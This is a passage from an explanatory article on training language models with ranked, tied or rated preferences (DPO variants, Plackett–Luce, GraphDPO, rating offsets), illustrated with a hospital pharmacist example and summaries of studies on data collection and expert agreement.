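Tang and Feng tested several of these options on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They generated several answers to each prompt in UltraFeedback, a public collection of general questions and tasks, and had a reward model judge them. In the main experiments, they used lists of five answers and ranked only the best two. This implies seven pairs, because the best answer is preferred to the other four and the second-best to the remaining three.

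The researchers used three tests, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard compare the trained model's answers with those of older GPT-4 models, and the UltraFeedback test compares them with the preferred answers in that collection. The figures are win rates in per cent.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | Arena-Hard | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
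| DPO, best against worst | 40.2 | 41.2 | 32.6 | 62.4 |
| DPO, all pairs from the top two | 38.5 | 33.0 | 29.6 | 52.0 |
| Plackett–Luce, top two | 47.7 | 40.1 | 35.8 | 64.0 |
| Mallows, top two | 53.0 | 42.0 | 37.2 | 68.9 |

Training on all the implied pairs gave worse results on every measure than training on one pair. A likely reason is that the additional pairs include answers that are close in quality, such as the first and second, and ordinary DPO gives these pairs full weight. The Plackett–Luce loss did better than the single pair on three measures but not on the one that corrects for length, so some of its advantage may come from longer answers.

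The last row uses a different model of choice, the Mallows-type model chosen by Tang and Feng, in which the better of two answers wins with a fixed probability, however large or small the difference between them. Their loss gives the most weight to pairs whose implicit rewards are nearly equal, and little to pairs whose implicit rewards are far apart, whether or not their order matches the label. Ordinary DPO gives the most weight to pairs whose implicit rewards are far apart in the wrong order according to the label, even when the label itself is mistaken.

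Tang and Feng also varied how much of the five-answer order they used. With the Mallows loss, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate was 51.2% when they used only the winner, 53.0% with the top two, 52.6% with the top three and 51.1% with the full order. These differences are about as large as the statistical error. Tang and Feng suggest that the lower places are harder to judge and add noise. Ranking only the top two would save a busy pharmacist time, but for the ward answers it would group C and D together as losers and leave out the difference that could injure a patient.

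In October 2026, Haldar and colleagues compared pairs with whole rankings more directly. They took 4,000 UltraFeedback prompts and had five model configurations, ranging from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model down to one with 1.5 billion parameters, each write one answer per prompt. A reward model, rather than experts, ranked the answers by scoring them. To keep only confident rankings, the researchers trained on the 1,675 prompts for which every answer scored at least 0.5 points above the next.

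They trained both ways for the same number of steps. Each step used either 16 rankings or 160 pairs, the number of pairs in 16 rankings of five answers. They then sorted the answers to 369 unseen prompts by the trained model's average log-probability per token and compared that order with the reward model's using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for no relation and −1 for opposite orders.

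| Training | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.031 | −0.043 | 0.439 |
| Pairwise DPO | 0.100 | 0.042 | 0.448 |
| Plackett–Luce DPO | 0.113 | 0.047 | 0.453 |
| f-RPO, total variation | 0.149 | 0.129 | 0.486 |
| f-RPO, reverse KL | 0.165 | 0.154 | 0.483 |

Plackett–Luce slightly outperformed pairwise DPO at all three model sizes, though at 1.5 billion parameters the difference was about as large as the standard error. f-RPO, the researchers' own family of losses, produced a bigger improvement.

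f-RPO gives each place in the ranking a preferred weight and a rejected weight. With four answers and the weights that Haldar and colleagues chose, A carries 50% of the preferred weight, B 33% and C 17%, while D carries 64% of the rejected weight, C 28% and B 8%. Training then separates the two weighted groups, and the variants differ in how they measure the separation. In the reverse KL variant, an answer's preferred weight multiplies $e^{-r}$ and its rejected weight multiplies $r$, where $r$ is the implicit reward. Unlike the DPO and Plackett–Luce losses, this loss depends on the implicit rewards themselves and not only on their differences, so it rises steeply if the best answer becomes less likely. The step from 0.113 to 0.165 therefore reflects a change in the kind of loss. The step from 0.100 to 0.113 is the fair measure of what a whole ranking adds over its pairs.

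Even 0.165 is a weak correlation, and sorting existing answers is a different task from writing good ones. For written answers, Haldar and colleagues compared the ranking methods with one another but not with pairwise DPO. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the Plackett–Luce model's answers beat those of its own base model 57% of the time for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 49% for Llama 8B. The total variation version of f-RPO beat its base model 81% and 55% of the time.

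The data were also easier than a hospital's would be. Before filtering, the smallest model's answer came last in 80% of the rankings, so part of the training signal was which model had written the text. Clear gaps between answers may also explain why longer rankings helped Haldar and colleagues, while Tang and Feng gained nothing from the lower-ranked answers. A pharmacist comparing four answers from one model would find many more of them hard to separate.

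### Ties and answers that experts cannot compare

A pharmacist might find answers B and C equally good, which is a tie. The answers are *incomparable* if the pharmacist thinks B's bare dose is more useful and C's advice to call the pharmacy is safer, but sees no sensible way to weigh usefulness against safety. If the form requires a strict order, the pharmacist has to make up a preference in both cases.

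Many developers throw such pairs away. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, cite the makers of Llama 3, who discarded pairs of similar answers before DPO. To keep them, Chen and colleagues replaced the Bradley–Terry model with either of two older models that give a probability to ties. One of them, by Rao and Kupper, supposes that a judge can't perceive small differences and declares a winner only when the difference passes a threshold $\alpha$:

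$$P(\text{first wins}) = \sigma(m - \alpha), \qquad P(\text{second wins}) = \sigma(-m - \alpha)$$

Here $m$ is the margin, and the remaining probability is that of a tie. Chen and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1.10, so that two equally good answers tie half the time. At a margin of 1, the first answer has a 48% chance of winning, an 11% chance of losing and a 42% chance of tying. The loss pushes the margin up when the expert declares a winner, and towards zero from either side when the expert declares a tie, which ordinary DPO cannot do.

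They tested this on translation and summarisation. For Chinese to English, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote 32 translations of each sentence. The best and worst by an automatic quality score formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair, with the slightly higher-scoring one as the nominal winner. This gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO made the translations worse at almost every distance from the reference model. With the tie-aware losses, adding them did no harm, and the models did about as well as those trained with ordinary DPO on the clear pairs alone, while staying closer to the reference model.

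Models trained only on clear pairs were overconfident on ties. Given two translations of nearly equal quality, they mostly put the probability that one was better close to 0 or 1. With beta at 0.1, the Rao–Kupper rule identified 33% of unseen ties after ordinary DPO on clear pairs and 72% after tie-aware training, although its accuracy on clear pairs fell from 87% to 75%. The ties came from an automatic score rather than from asking judges whether they had a preference, so the results may not carry over to experts who deliberately mark two answers as equal.

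Incomparable answers need a different treatment, because "I can't say" is no evidence that the answers are equally good. Suppose the pharmacist is sure that A is better than B but cannot place C against either. If training forced C to have the same reward as A and the same reward as B, then A and B would have to be equal too, and the one firm judgment would disappear. Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, avoid this by adding up the Plackett–Luce probabilities of every complete ranking that fits what the judge did say. Here there are three: A, B, C; A, C, B; and C, A, B. Their sum simplifies to

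$$\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

which is the Bradley–Terry probability that A beats B. C has dropped out, so the pharmacist's silence about it has no effect on the loss.

If the pharmacist puts A first and D last but leaves B and C unordered, two full rankings are consistent with that. With the rewards from the worked example, their probabilities are 0.143 and 0.102. The sum is 0.246 and the loss is 1.40.

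*Beyond Pairs* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler rule, GraphDPO. It sorts the answers into groups, with tied or incomparable answers in the same group, and compares only across groups. For each answer ranked above at least one other, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of choosing it from a set containing itself and every answer in lower groups. In the example, A is compared with B, C and D, while B and C are each compared with D. This gives losses of 0.79, 0.31 and 0.47, which GraphDPO averages. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.207 instead of 0.246, because the rule treats B's win over D and C's win over D as independent, even though D is more likely to lose to C if it has lost to B.

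Grouping answers also creates comparisons that nobody made, because every answer in the second group counts as worse than every answer in the first and better than every answer in the third. In their programming experiments, Liu and colleagues grouped programs by the share of tests passed, so a program that passed two tests ranked above one that passed only a single, different test. Yamashita and colleagues would leave those two programs unordered, and count one program as better than another only if it passes every test the other passes and at least one more.

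Adding up rankings can take a lot of computation. In *Mult-DPO*, Zhu, Steck and colleagues (2026) study recommender systems, where a user may like ten films equally, and ten films can be ordered in 3.6 million ways. They replace the exact sum with a formula that is quick to compute and never gives a lower loss than the exact one. They also extend it to several levels of preference, such as star ratings. A hospital would have little need for this formula, since experts rank only a handful of answers. Yamashita and colleagues computed the exact sum for groups of eight programs by working through subsets of answers instead of whole orders, which added less than 0.1% to the training time.

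Liu and colleagues tested GraphDPO with eight answers per prompt, which the model generated anew during training. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy was 87.1% with DPO on the best and worst answers, 88.8% with a Plackett–Luce loss on a strict order and 92.4% with GraphDPO. Answers to these problems are either right or wrong, so a strict order of eight must mostly rank equally good answers arbitrarily. GraphDPO's lead over the Plackett–Luce loss therefore fits the idea that invented preferences do harm. But DPO used only two of the eight answers, so some of GraphDPO's lead over it may come from using more data.

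Yamashita and colleagues make the missing comparison with ordinary DPO, trained on every pair of answers that the tests could order. The figures are the percentage of tasks in which the model met every requirement.

| Task and model | Before training | DPO, all ordered pairs | GraphDPO | Sum over rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short Python problems (MBPP), Qwen3-0.6B | 30.0 | 39.7 | 41.3 | 44.7 |
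| Short Python problems (MBPP), Qwen3-4B | 62.4 | 66.3 | 65.9 | 67.9 |
| Introductory coding problems (APPS), Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 20.5 | 21.7 | 21.8 | 25.9 |
| Instructions with several constraints (IFM5), Qwen3-4B | 27.1 | 61.0 | 59.6 | 61.3 |

The sum over rankings came first each time, by about four points in one case and by almost nothing in another. GraphDPO was no better overall than plain pairs. The benefit of a joint loss therefore seems real but variable, and a small project might reasonably start with all pairs and no special loss. These judgments all came from automatic tests, which are consistent. Liu and colleagues say they have not tried GraphDPO on noisy human preferences.

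Leaving answers unordered can make a prompt useless for training. If the pharmacist finds every answer better than the others in some respect and worse in another, the ranking contains no comparisons for the model to learn from.

### Using the size of the gaps

None of these losses accounts for the step from C to D mattering more than the step from A to B. If the pharmacist also rates the answers out of ten, say 9 for A, 8 for B, 5 for C and 1 for D, the developers can use the differences between the ratings.

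Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, subtract an offset $\Delta$ from the margin inside the loss:

$$-\log \sigma(m - \Delta)$$

The offset grows with the difference in ratings, at a rate the developers set. If the offset is half the difference, it is 0.5 for (A, B) and 2 for (C, D). In the worked example both pairs have a margin of 0.5, so ordinary DPO gives each a loss of 0.474 and a gradient weight of 0.38. With the offsets, the losses become 0.69 and 1.70 and the weights become 0.50 and 0.82, so training now gives more weight to the pair with the dangerous answer.

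Amini and colleagues repeated the film review task from the original DPO experiments and looked for the runs with the best trade-offs, those that no other run beat on both reward and closeness to the reference model. The share of these runs that used an offset was 100% with 5,000 pairs, 66% with 7,500 and 100% with 10,000. On a second task, steering a model away from toxic text, the share was 100% with 8,000 and 9,000 pairs and 57% with 10,000. They conclude that offsets help most when pairs are few, which the second task supports better than the first. They also trained a summarisation model with offsets from human ratings, and on average its summaries beat human-written ones more often than ordinary DPO's summaries did.

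*Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) derives a loss of the same form in a different way. Its method, RDPO, adds the rating to the reward in the original objective and repeats the DPO derivation, which gives an offset proportional to the rating gap. The derivation shows that, in the ideal policy, an offset adds the rating to the reward implied by the experts' choices. If the same pharmacist gives both the ranking and the ratings in one sitting, the same opinion counts twice, and the policy moves further from the reference model than the choices alone justify.

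Their second method, ML-RDPO, treats the rating gap as a noisy measurement of the true difference in reward:

$$-\log \sigma(m) + \frac{(\Delta - m)^2}{2V}$$

$\Delta$ is now the rating gap in units of reward, and $V$ is the variance of the error in that gap, so a small $V$ means the developers trust the ratings. The first term is the ordinary DPO loss, which keeps falling as the margin grows. The second term pulls the margin towards the rating gap. With $V$ at 1 and the gaps of 0.5 and 2 from the example, the loss is lowest at margins of about 0.81 for (A, B) and 2.11 for (C, D). The two terms can use different data, so a hospital could combine rankings of answers to some prompts with ratings of answers to others.

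Viano and colleagues prove that accurate ratings can greatly reduce the amount of data needed. The known guarantee for DPO contains a factor that grows exponentially with the range of possible rewards, and the guarantees for their methods do not. The proof compares worst-case guarantees, so the practical gain may be much smaller. They also prove that the methods tolerate some error in the ratings. In tests on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, RDPO had the highest average win rate against the starting models, followed by ML-RDPO, then DPO and methods that used ratings alone.

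They cite GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback as an example of accurate enough ratings, but acknowledge that people's ratings are usually noisier than their comparisons. Using the gaps between ratings removes one source of noise, since a pharmacist who rates everything a point too high leaves every gap unchanged. It doesn't help when one pharmacist uses the whole scale from 1 to 10 and another stays between 5 and 8. The two pharmacists may agree completely about the four answers, but the first one's ratings would produce offsets three times as large.

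## Collecting rankings from experts

Training can only use what the experts recorded, much of which depends on which questions and answers the developers chose to show them and what they asked about the answers. Careful collection can reduce three problems with preference data that Liu and colleagues identify in their survey of DPO: annotators with different preferences, pairs that are hard to tell apart, and noise.

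### Prompts and candidate answers

The hospital's developers could start with real questions from doctors, after removing anything that identifies a patient. Exam questions are easier to obtain, but they are tidy and complete, while a doctor on a ward may leave out the patient's weight or ask two things at once. A random sample of ward questions will include few of the rare ones where a mistake is most dangerous, so the developers would have to add some.

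Next, the model writes several answers to each prompt. Developers control how varied these are with a setting called *temperature*, which determines how random the choice of each token is. If the temperature is too low, the four answers will be nearly identical and the pharmacist will have little to compare, but if it is too high, the pharmacist will spend time on strange mistakes that doctors would rarely see in normal use.

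Generating more candidates makes it more likely that at least one is good. If the model gives the right dose 30% of the time, the chance of at least one correct answer is 76% with four candidates and 94% with eight. If the model is right only 5% of the time, the chances are 19% and 34%. But eight answers form 28 pairs instead of six, and an expert may find it hard to keep them all in mind.

### What the expert sees and records

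The ranking instructions have to define "better" for the field. For the ward questions, they might require pharmacists to check every dose against a reference book, because a tired reader could otherwise accept D for its confident tone. The instructions would also need to specify whether a cautious answer without a dose ranks above a correct dose without an explanation. A trial with a few prompts can show where the pharmacists interpret the instructions differently.

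The form should hide who or what wrote each answer, because a pharmacist who knows that a colleague wrote one may favour it or judge it more harshly. This blinding is never perfect, since layout and phrasing can reveal that a model wrote an answer. The form should also shuffle the answers for each expert, so that a tendency to favour the first does not always benefit the same answer.

The effect of answer order is easy to measure in AI judges. In *Varying Shades of Wrong*, Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024) asked language models which of two wrong answers was less wrong. Llama-3-8B chose correctly 49.6% of the time, no better than guessing. When they repeated each comparison with the answers swapped and discarded inconsistent judgements, accuracy on the rest was 53.3%. For GPT-3.5, accuracy rose from 49.4% to 53.6%. Experts are probably more consistent than these models, but a project could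 check by showing them a few pairs again in the opposite order.

The form also needs separate options for answers that are equal and answers that are impossible to compare, since the two cases call for different losses. A short reason for each verdict is useful too, even though DPO does not use it. If the pharmacists' notes mostly mention clear explanations and seldom mention doses, the developers know that the rankings will mainly teach the model to explain clearly, and they can change the instructions or choose other prompts.

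### Several criteria in one ranking

An expert can rank the answers overall or separately for accuracy, safety, completeness and tone. An overall ranking is quicker, but it combines the criteria with weights that nobody writes down. Suppose two pharmacists agree on the following marks out of ten for accuracy and safety. Answer B has a low safety mark because it gives a dose with no blood test or explanation, and answer C has a low accuracy mark because it is true but vague.

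| Answer | Accuracy | Safety | Average, equal weights | Average, safety weighted three to one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| B | 9 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| C | 4 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The pharmacist who weights the criteria equally ranks B above C, and the one who gives safety three times the weight ranks C above B, although they agree on every fact and every mark. Their rankings enter the training data as the pairs (B, C) and (C, B), which cancel each other at the first training step. The developers cannot tell from these pairs whether the pharmacists have different priorities or one of them made a mistake.

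*MentalHospital* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated psychiatric clinic where language models play the doctor. When a patient reported feeling anxious and sometimes hearing strange sounds, GPT-5.5 immediately asked whether the sounds were like whispering in the ear or came from outside, while Qwen3-14B said how frightening that must be and invited the patient to say more. On a scale of 1 to 5, GPT-5.5 scored 1 for empathy and 4 for interviewing skill, while Qwen3-14B scored 4 and 1. The totals are equal, so an overall ranking would depend on how the two scores were weighted. Over the whole interview, GPT-5.5 uncovered 90% of the facts in the patient's record and Qwen3-14B uncovered 7.5%.

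The hospital can handle this by setting the weights itself and having pharmacists score each answer on each criterion. Alternatively, it can keep only the pairs in which one answer is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. In the table, this second method keeps five of the six pairs and drops B against C.

Some criteria should not be traded off against others. Yang and colleagues wrote marking schemes that cap the score for certain failures. A clinical note that leaves out the mental status examination, for example, can score no higher than 2 out of 5, however well written it is. A hospital could likewise rule that an answer with a dangerous dose always ranks below one without.

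### The model's own answers or someone else's

On-policy candidates contain the model's own mistakes, such as the full dose in D. Candidates from another model might contain mistakes that the hospital's model never makes, such as confusing two drug names, and the pharmacist would then spend time on comparisons of little use. But outside answers can also contain good content that the hospital's model would hardly ever produce.

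Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?*, compared the two sources on three models. They trained each model for two rounds on UltraFeedback prompts, using either the collection's existing answers (off-policy) or new ones from the model in training (on-policy). PairRM, a preference model, labelled all the pairs. The figures are length-corrected percentage win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

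| Training | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B after SFT | Phi-2 (2.7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Off-policy | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| On-policy | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Off-policy, then off-policy | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Off-policy, then on-policy | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| On-policy, then off-policy | 36.4 | about 22 | 5.7 |
| On-policy, then on-policy | 44.5 | about 19 | 5.6 |

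In the first round, Llama-3 gained about three times as much from its own answers as from other models' answers. Zephyr gained more from other models' answers in that round, and more from its own afterwards. Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages of training. A model first needs varied answers to learn what people prefer. Later it needs good answers, which it can by then generate itself.

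The explanation fits Llama-3 and Zephyr well. The Phi-2 results are weak evidence either way, because none of the seven figures differs from the starting point by more than 1.6 points. Meta had already preference-trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and many of the open models that a hospital might start from have also had preference training, so on-policy candidates look like the better default. If the model rarely gives an acceptable answer in the specialty, a first round with answers from a stronger model may be worth the effort. Experts could also write answers, but the model might then learn their style instead of the content.

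The candidate answers also go out of date because the model changes as it trains. Llama-3 gained a further 10 points from a second round with fresh answers. PairRM could label these immediately, but a hospital would have to ask its pharmacists to come back and rank them.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, mixed the two sources by adding on-policy pairs, in which the rejected answer came from the model itself, to pairs of existing answers. When on-policy pairs made up 10% of the data, the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4% if the chosen answers were good, and from 25.8% to 27.7% if they were poor. Raising the share to 20% brought no further gain. In the set with good chosen answers, the score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell by about two points.

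### The best of four bad answers

Even a ranking of four wrong doses produces a chosen answer, and Pan and colleagues show what DPO does with such data. Suppose the chosen and rejected answers to a prompt are independent draws from two distributions, $\pi_c$ and $\pi_r$. The policy that minimises the DPO loss is then

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_c(y \mid x)}{\pi_r(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

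If an answer is chosen twice as often as it is rejected, its probability is multiplied by 2 when beta is 1 and by $2^{10}$, or 1,024, when beta is 0.1, before all probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. The formula does not account for whether the answer is good. A correct answer that never appears among the candidates has no ratio, so the pairs provide no direct training signal to raise its probability.

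One experiment tested how the choice of chosen and rejected answers affects DPO, using an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model that had already been through SFT. A reward model sorted five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt from best to worst. When the worst answer was always the rejected one, changing the chosen answer from the second-worst to the best raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the best answer was always the chosen one, changing the rejected answer from the second-best to the worst raised the win rate only from 33.6% to 36.5%.

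The researchers then separated the effect of the chosen answers' quality from that of the gap between chosen and rejected answers. Using better chosen answers with a similar gap added 7 to 9 points, while widening the gap with the same chosen answers added about 1. Poor pairs were much less useful than good ones, but even the model trained on the two worst answers did far better than the untrained model, which won 12.7% of the time.

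Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) make a stronger case for poor pairs in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, the work Lambert cites on learning from differences in quality. They removed all answers from UltraFeedback by models about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B or stronger, and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the rest. SFT on the chosen answers lowered the model's average score over eight tests from 63.9 to 56.1, because the model learned to imitate weaker ones. DPO on the same answers, paired with still weaker ones, raised the score from 63.9 to 64.5.

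They also trained the same Tülu model that Pan and colleagues used, with answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model as chosen and answers from the 1.5-billion-parameter version as rejected. The average over 11 tests rose from 57.2 to 63.4. The original Tülu 3 preference data, whose answers came from much larger models and were judged by GPT-4o, gave 63.0. The quality of the chosen answers mattered up to roughly the level of the model being trained, and had little effect beyond that.

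The two studies' results differ partly because they measure different things. Pan and colleagues found their largest effects on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general conversation, and much smaller ones on school mathematics and exam knowledge. Geng and colleagues averaged results over tests that mostly cover knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and programming. Their larger models were also better than the smaller ones in many ways, so thousands of pairs together gave a generally useful training signal.

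A wider gap did not always help either. The Tülu model got worse when Geng and colleagues trained it on answers from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model paired with answers from smaller Qwen models of 32 or 14 billion parameters. The probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected answers fell, and the researchers suspect that training was suppressing rejected answers that were better than the model's own.

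For a hospital, the most worrying of their results comes from a toy experiment. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally wrote about six bold headings per answer. After the researchers trained it to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two, it wrote 81, making almost every word a heading. The model learned from the pairs that more headings were better, but not how many were enough. Similarly, if every candidate answer gives too high a dose and pharmacists always prefer the lowest, the model could learn to keep lowering the dose until it is too small to treat the infection.

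Training on wrong answers alone can move a model towards right ones. Yao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 4,000 pairs in which both answers were wrong. The tasks included finding the shortest path through a network and filling in missing names from a set of facts. In the best cases, the remaining errors became 9% less severe by the researchers' measure, and accuracy rose by 7%. This is useful where no correct answers are available, but in a hospital, for example, pharmacists can supply the right dose.

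### Filtering, rejecting and correcting candidates

*Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2024) offered an early remedy, *filtered DPO*, which aims to remove pairs with a poor chosen answer. The method first trains a reward model on the preference data. Before each pass through the data, the policy writes a new answer to every prompt, and the reward model scores both that answer and the chosen one. If the new answer scores higher, the method permanently removes the pair from training.

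They filter on the chosen answer because a mistake there does more damage. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so making a bad answer more likely takes probability away from good ones. Making one good answer less likely does less harm, since the model can usually give another.

In one experiment, half the chosen answers were the better of two samples and the other half were the best of 16. A 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on this mixture with filtering did about as well as one trained with ordinary DPO only on data where every chosen answer was the best of 16. The researchers also tested a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's conversations, after replacing three quarters of the replies with the SFT model's own. On the helpfulness data, GPT-4o preferred the trained model's replies to the SFT model's in 54% of cases after ordinary DPO and 63% after filtering. On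 the harmlessness data, the figures were 89% and 94%.

Morimura and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a reward model, and that a specialist field such as law may need its own. A more serious problem for a hospital is that the filter still judges answers in the data relative to the model's own. If the model keeps giving wrong doses, its new answer will be no better than the wrong one in the data, and the pair will stay. The filter is also trained on the same rankings, so it cannot supply knowledge that the pharmacists did not record.

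A more direct approach is to have the pharmacist mark the last acceptable answer in the ranking. If that is B, the developers can train on every pair in which A or B is chosen and leave out (C, D), where the chosen answer is one they would not want doctors to see. If all four answers are unacceptable, they can drop the prompt from DPO or generate new candidates. Marking the answer takes the pharmacist a few seconds and records which answers are acceptable, which a ranking alone does not show. However, without (C, D), the model is not taught which of those two answers is more dangerous.

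The pharmacist can also correct the best candidate, for instance by changing only the dose, and the developers can pair the corrected version with the original. The two texts are identical up to the dose, so the training signal begins at the mistake, and most of the wording remains the model's own. Geng and colleagues suggest creating pairs by lightly editing weak answers by hand, but did not test this. Correction takes longer than ranking, so it makes most sense for prompts where every candidate is wrong but one is close.

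### How clinicians trained the MentalHospital evaluators

Yang and colleagues put much of this procedure into practice in July 2026. Their simulated clinic draws on 1,193 anonymised psychiatric records. A language model interviews a simulated patient, orders examinations, writes a clinical note, makes a diagnosis and proposes treatment. Software can check the facts and diagnoses against the record, but judging empathy or the quality of the reasoning takes a specialist. The researchers therefore trained five evaluators, called MentalEval, to imitate specialists' judgments. Each is an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that judges one criterion: empathy, interviewing skill, note quality, diagnostic rigour or choice of treatment.

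The prompt in this project is a piece of clinical work, such as an interview, together with the marking scheme. The answer is a written evaluation that ends in a score from 1 to 5. The researchers had 20 language models treat 200 cases three times each, producing 12,000 complete encounters. Five other large models then evaluated each piece of work. When enough of them agreed on a score, their evaluations became SFT examples, for a total of 45,236.

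When the five models disagreed, a clinician read the original work and all five evaluations and picked the one whose score and reasoning fitted best. Every evaluation with the same score as the clinician's pick counted as chosen, and the rest as rejected. For example, if the scores were 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4 and the clinician picked one of the 4s, there would be two chosen and three rejected evaluations, and so six possible pairs.

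The researchers collected 3,823 preference pairs in this way, an average of about 765 per evaluator. Each choice among five yields four to six pairs, so if they used every pair, the set came from roughly 640 to 960 clinician decisions. They trained each evaluator for three passes with beta at 0.3, using its SFT version as the reference model.

To test the evaluators, they had three experts independently score each piece of work from 40 new cases, and kept only the work to which all three gave the same score. The table shows the percentage of this work for which each evaluator gave exactly the experts' score.

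| Evaluator | Before training | After SFT | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 22.5 | 50.0 | 72.5 |
| Interviewing skill | 27.5 | 55.0 | 77.5 |
| Note quality | 40.0 | 70.0 | 77.5 |
| Diagnostic rigour | 47.5 | 72.5 | 87.5 |
| Choice of treatment | 42.5 | 72.5 | 80.0 |
| Average | 36.0 | 64.0 | 79.0 |

The average error fell from 0.71 points to 0.38 after SFT and 0.21 after DPO. Quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises large errors most and equals 1 for perfect agreement, rose from 0.759 to 0.879 and then 0.944. In a separate comparison, individual crowdworkers without specialist training gave exactly the same score as the experts 62.5% of the time, compared with 72.5% for MentalEval.

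DPO helped most with empathy and interviewing skill. All the percentages are multiples of 2.5, which suggests 40 test items per evaluator, so the gains for notes and treatment would amount to three items each. The test also excludes work that experts disagree about, although the clinicians' choices were meant to help with difficult cases. No evaluator had extra SFT on the evaluations that the clinicians chose, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the comparisons and how much from more expert data.

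The candidates came from five other models, so they were off-policy. The SFT stage probably reduced the mismatch, because each evaluator had already learned to imitate evaluations by those models. The clinicians' choices were also relative, so if all five models had misjudged an interview, the least mistaken evaluation still counted as chosen. Grouping the evaluations by score lost some information too. If two evaluations gave a 4, one for good reasons and one for bad, both counted as chosen even though the clinician had picked only one.

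## Errors and disagreement in the rankings

Suppose a second pharmacist ranks the same four answers and puts C above B. One of the pharmacists may have made a mistake, such as misreading the dose in B. Both may be judging competently but disagree because one gives more weight to caution. Or both may find B and C about equally good, and have chosen an order only because the form required one.

A second look usually corrects a slip but doesn't settle a real disagreement, because each pharmacist would give the same verdict again. With a near-tie, one pharmacist might give different verdicts on different days. The training data contain only the order, so all three cases look alike. Researchers often call all three *label noise*, meaning preference labels that differ from what careful or repeated expert judgment would give, but a well-considered minority verdict doesn't fit that definition.

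### How often specialists agree

Doctors often disagree when choosing between two model answers. In *MedSonor* (2026), six physicians compared answers from seven medical and general models without knowing which model wrote each answer. On the 18 comparisons that all six judged, pairs of physicians made the same choice 59.6% of the time, counting a tie as a separate choice. All six agreed on four of the 18. The sample is small, and the 95% interval for the pairwise agreement rate is 46% to 74%.

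Experts agree more when they judge whether an answer is correct. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians judged answers one at a time, and any two of them agreed on correctness 84% of the time on average. Their average *kappa* was 0.61, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They agreed less about how difficult the questions were, with a score of 0.21 on a similar scale. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated emotional support from language models, with a kappa of 0.80 for soothing, 0.69 for reframing and 0.40 for endorsement. In *MedKIT* (2026), two clinicians' scores for open-ended answers had a rank correlation of 0.62, and the disagreements were mostly about treatments that might be equivalent or questions with several reasonable answers.

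Experts' ratings of explanations can be close to random. In *Performance Evaluation of Open-Source Large Language Models for Assisting Pathology Report Writing* (2026), five pathologists and three clinicians scored explanatory texts. The study measured their agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the texts. For a single rater, the highest ICC for any model was 0.14 among pathologists and 0.23 among clinicians. Averaging over the raters in each group raised these to 0.44 and 0.47.

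The choice of measure can make agreement look better or worse than it is. *DIYHealth Suite* (2026) reports kappas of 0.65 to 0.81 for five raters who each ranked six answers, but it counts two ranks as agreeing if they are at most one place apart. By this rule, two raters would agree completely even if one ranking swapped the other's first and second answers, third and fourth, and fifth and sixth, although they would order three of the 15 pairs of answers differently.

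In *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), three physicians judged which simulated patient was more realistic in 41 scenarios. Kappa was −0.06 despite substantial raw agreement, because nearly all the preferences favoured the same simulator, which makes the agreement expected by chance very high. One physician, a gastroenterologist, marked 22 scenarios as "comparable", mostly ones outside that specialty. A tie can therefore mean that the rater lacks the expertise to judge.

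Agreement between experts gives a rough idea of the error rate. If two pharmacists each independently reverse the true order of a pair with probability $\varepsilon$, they agree with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^2 + \varepsilon^2$. A *flip rate* $\varepsilon$ of 10% gives 82% agreement, and 20% gives 68%. Agreement of 60% implies a flip rate of about 28%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, suggests that flip rates of 5% to 20% cover most real annotation. The physicians in *MedSonor* seem to fall outside that range, but they could also declare ties, and some of their disagreement was probably a real difference of opinion rather than error, which a flip rate doesn't describe.

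### How one mistake spreads

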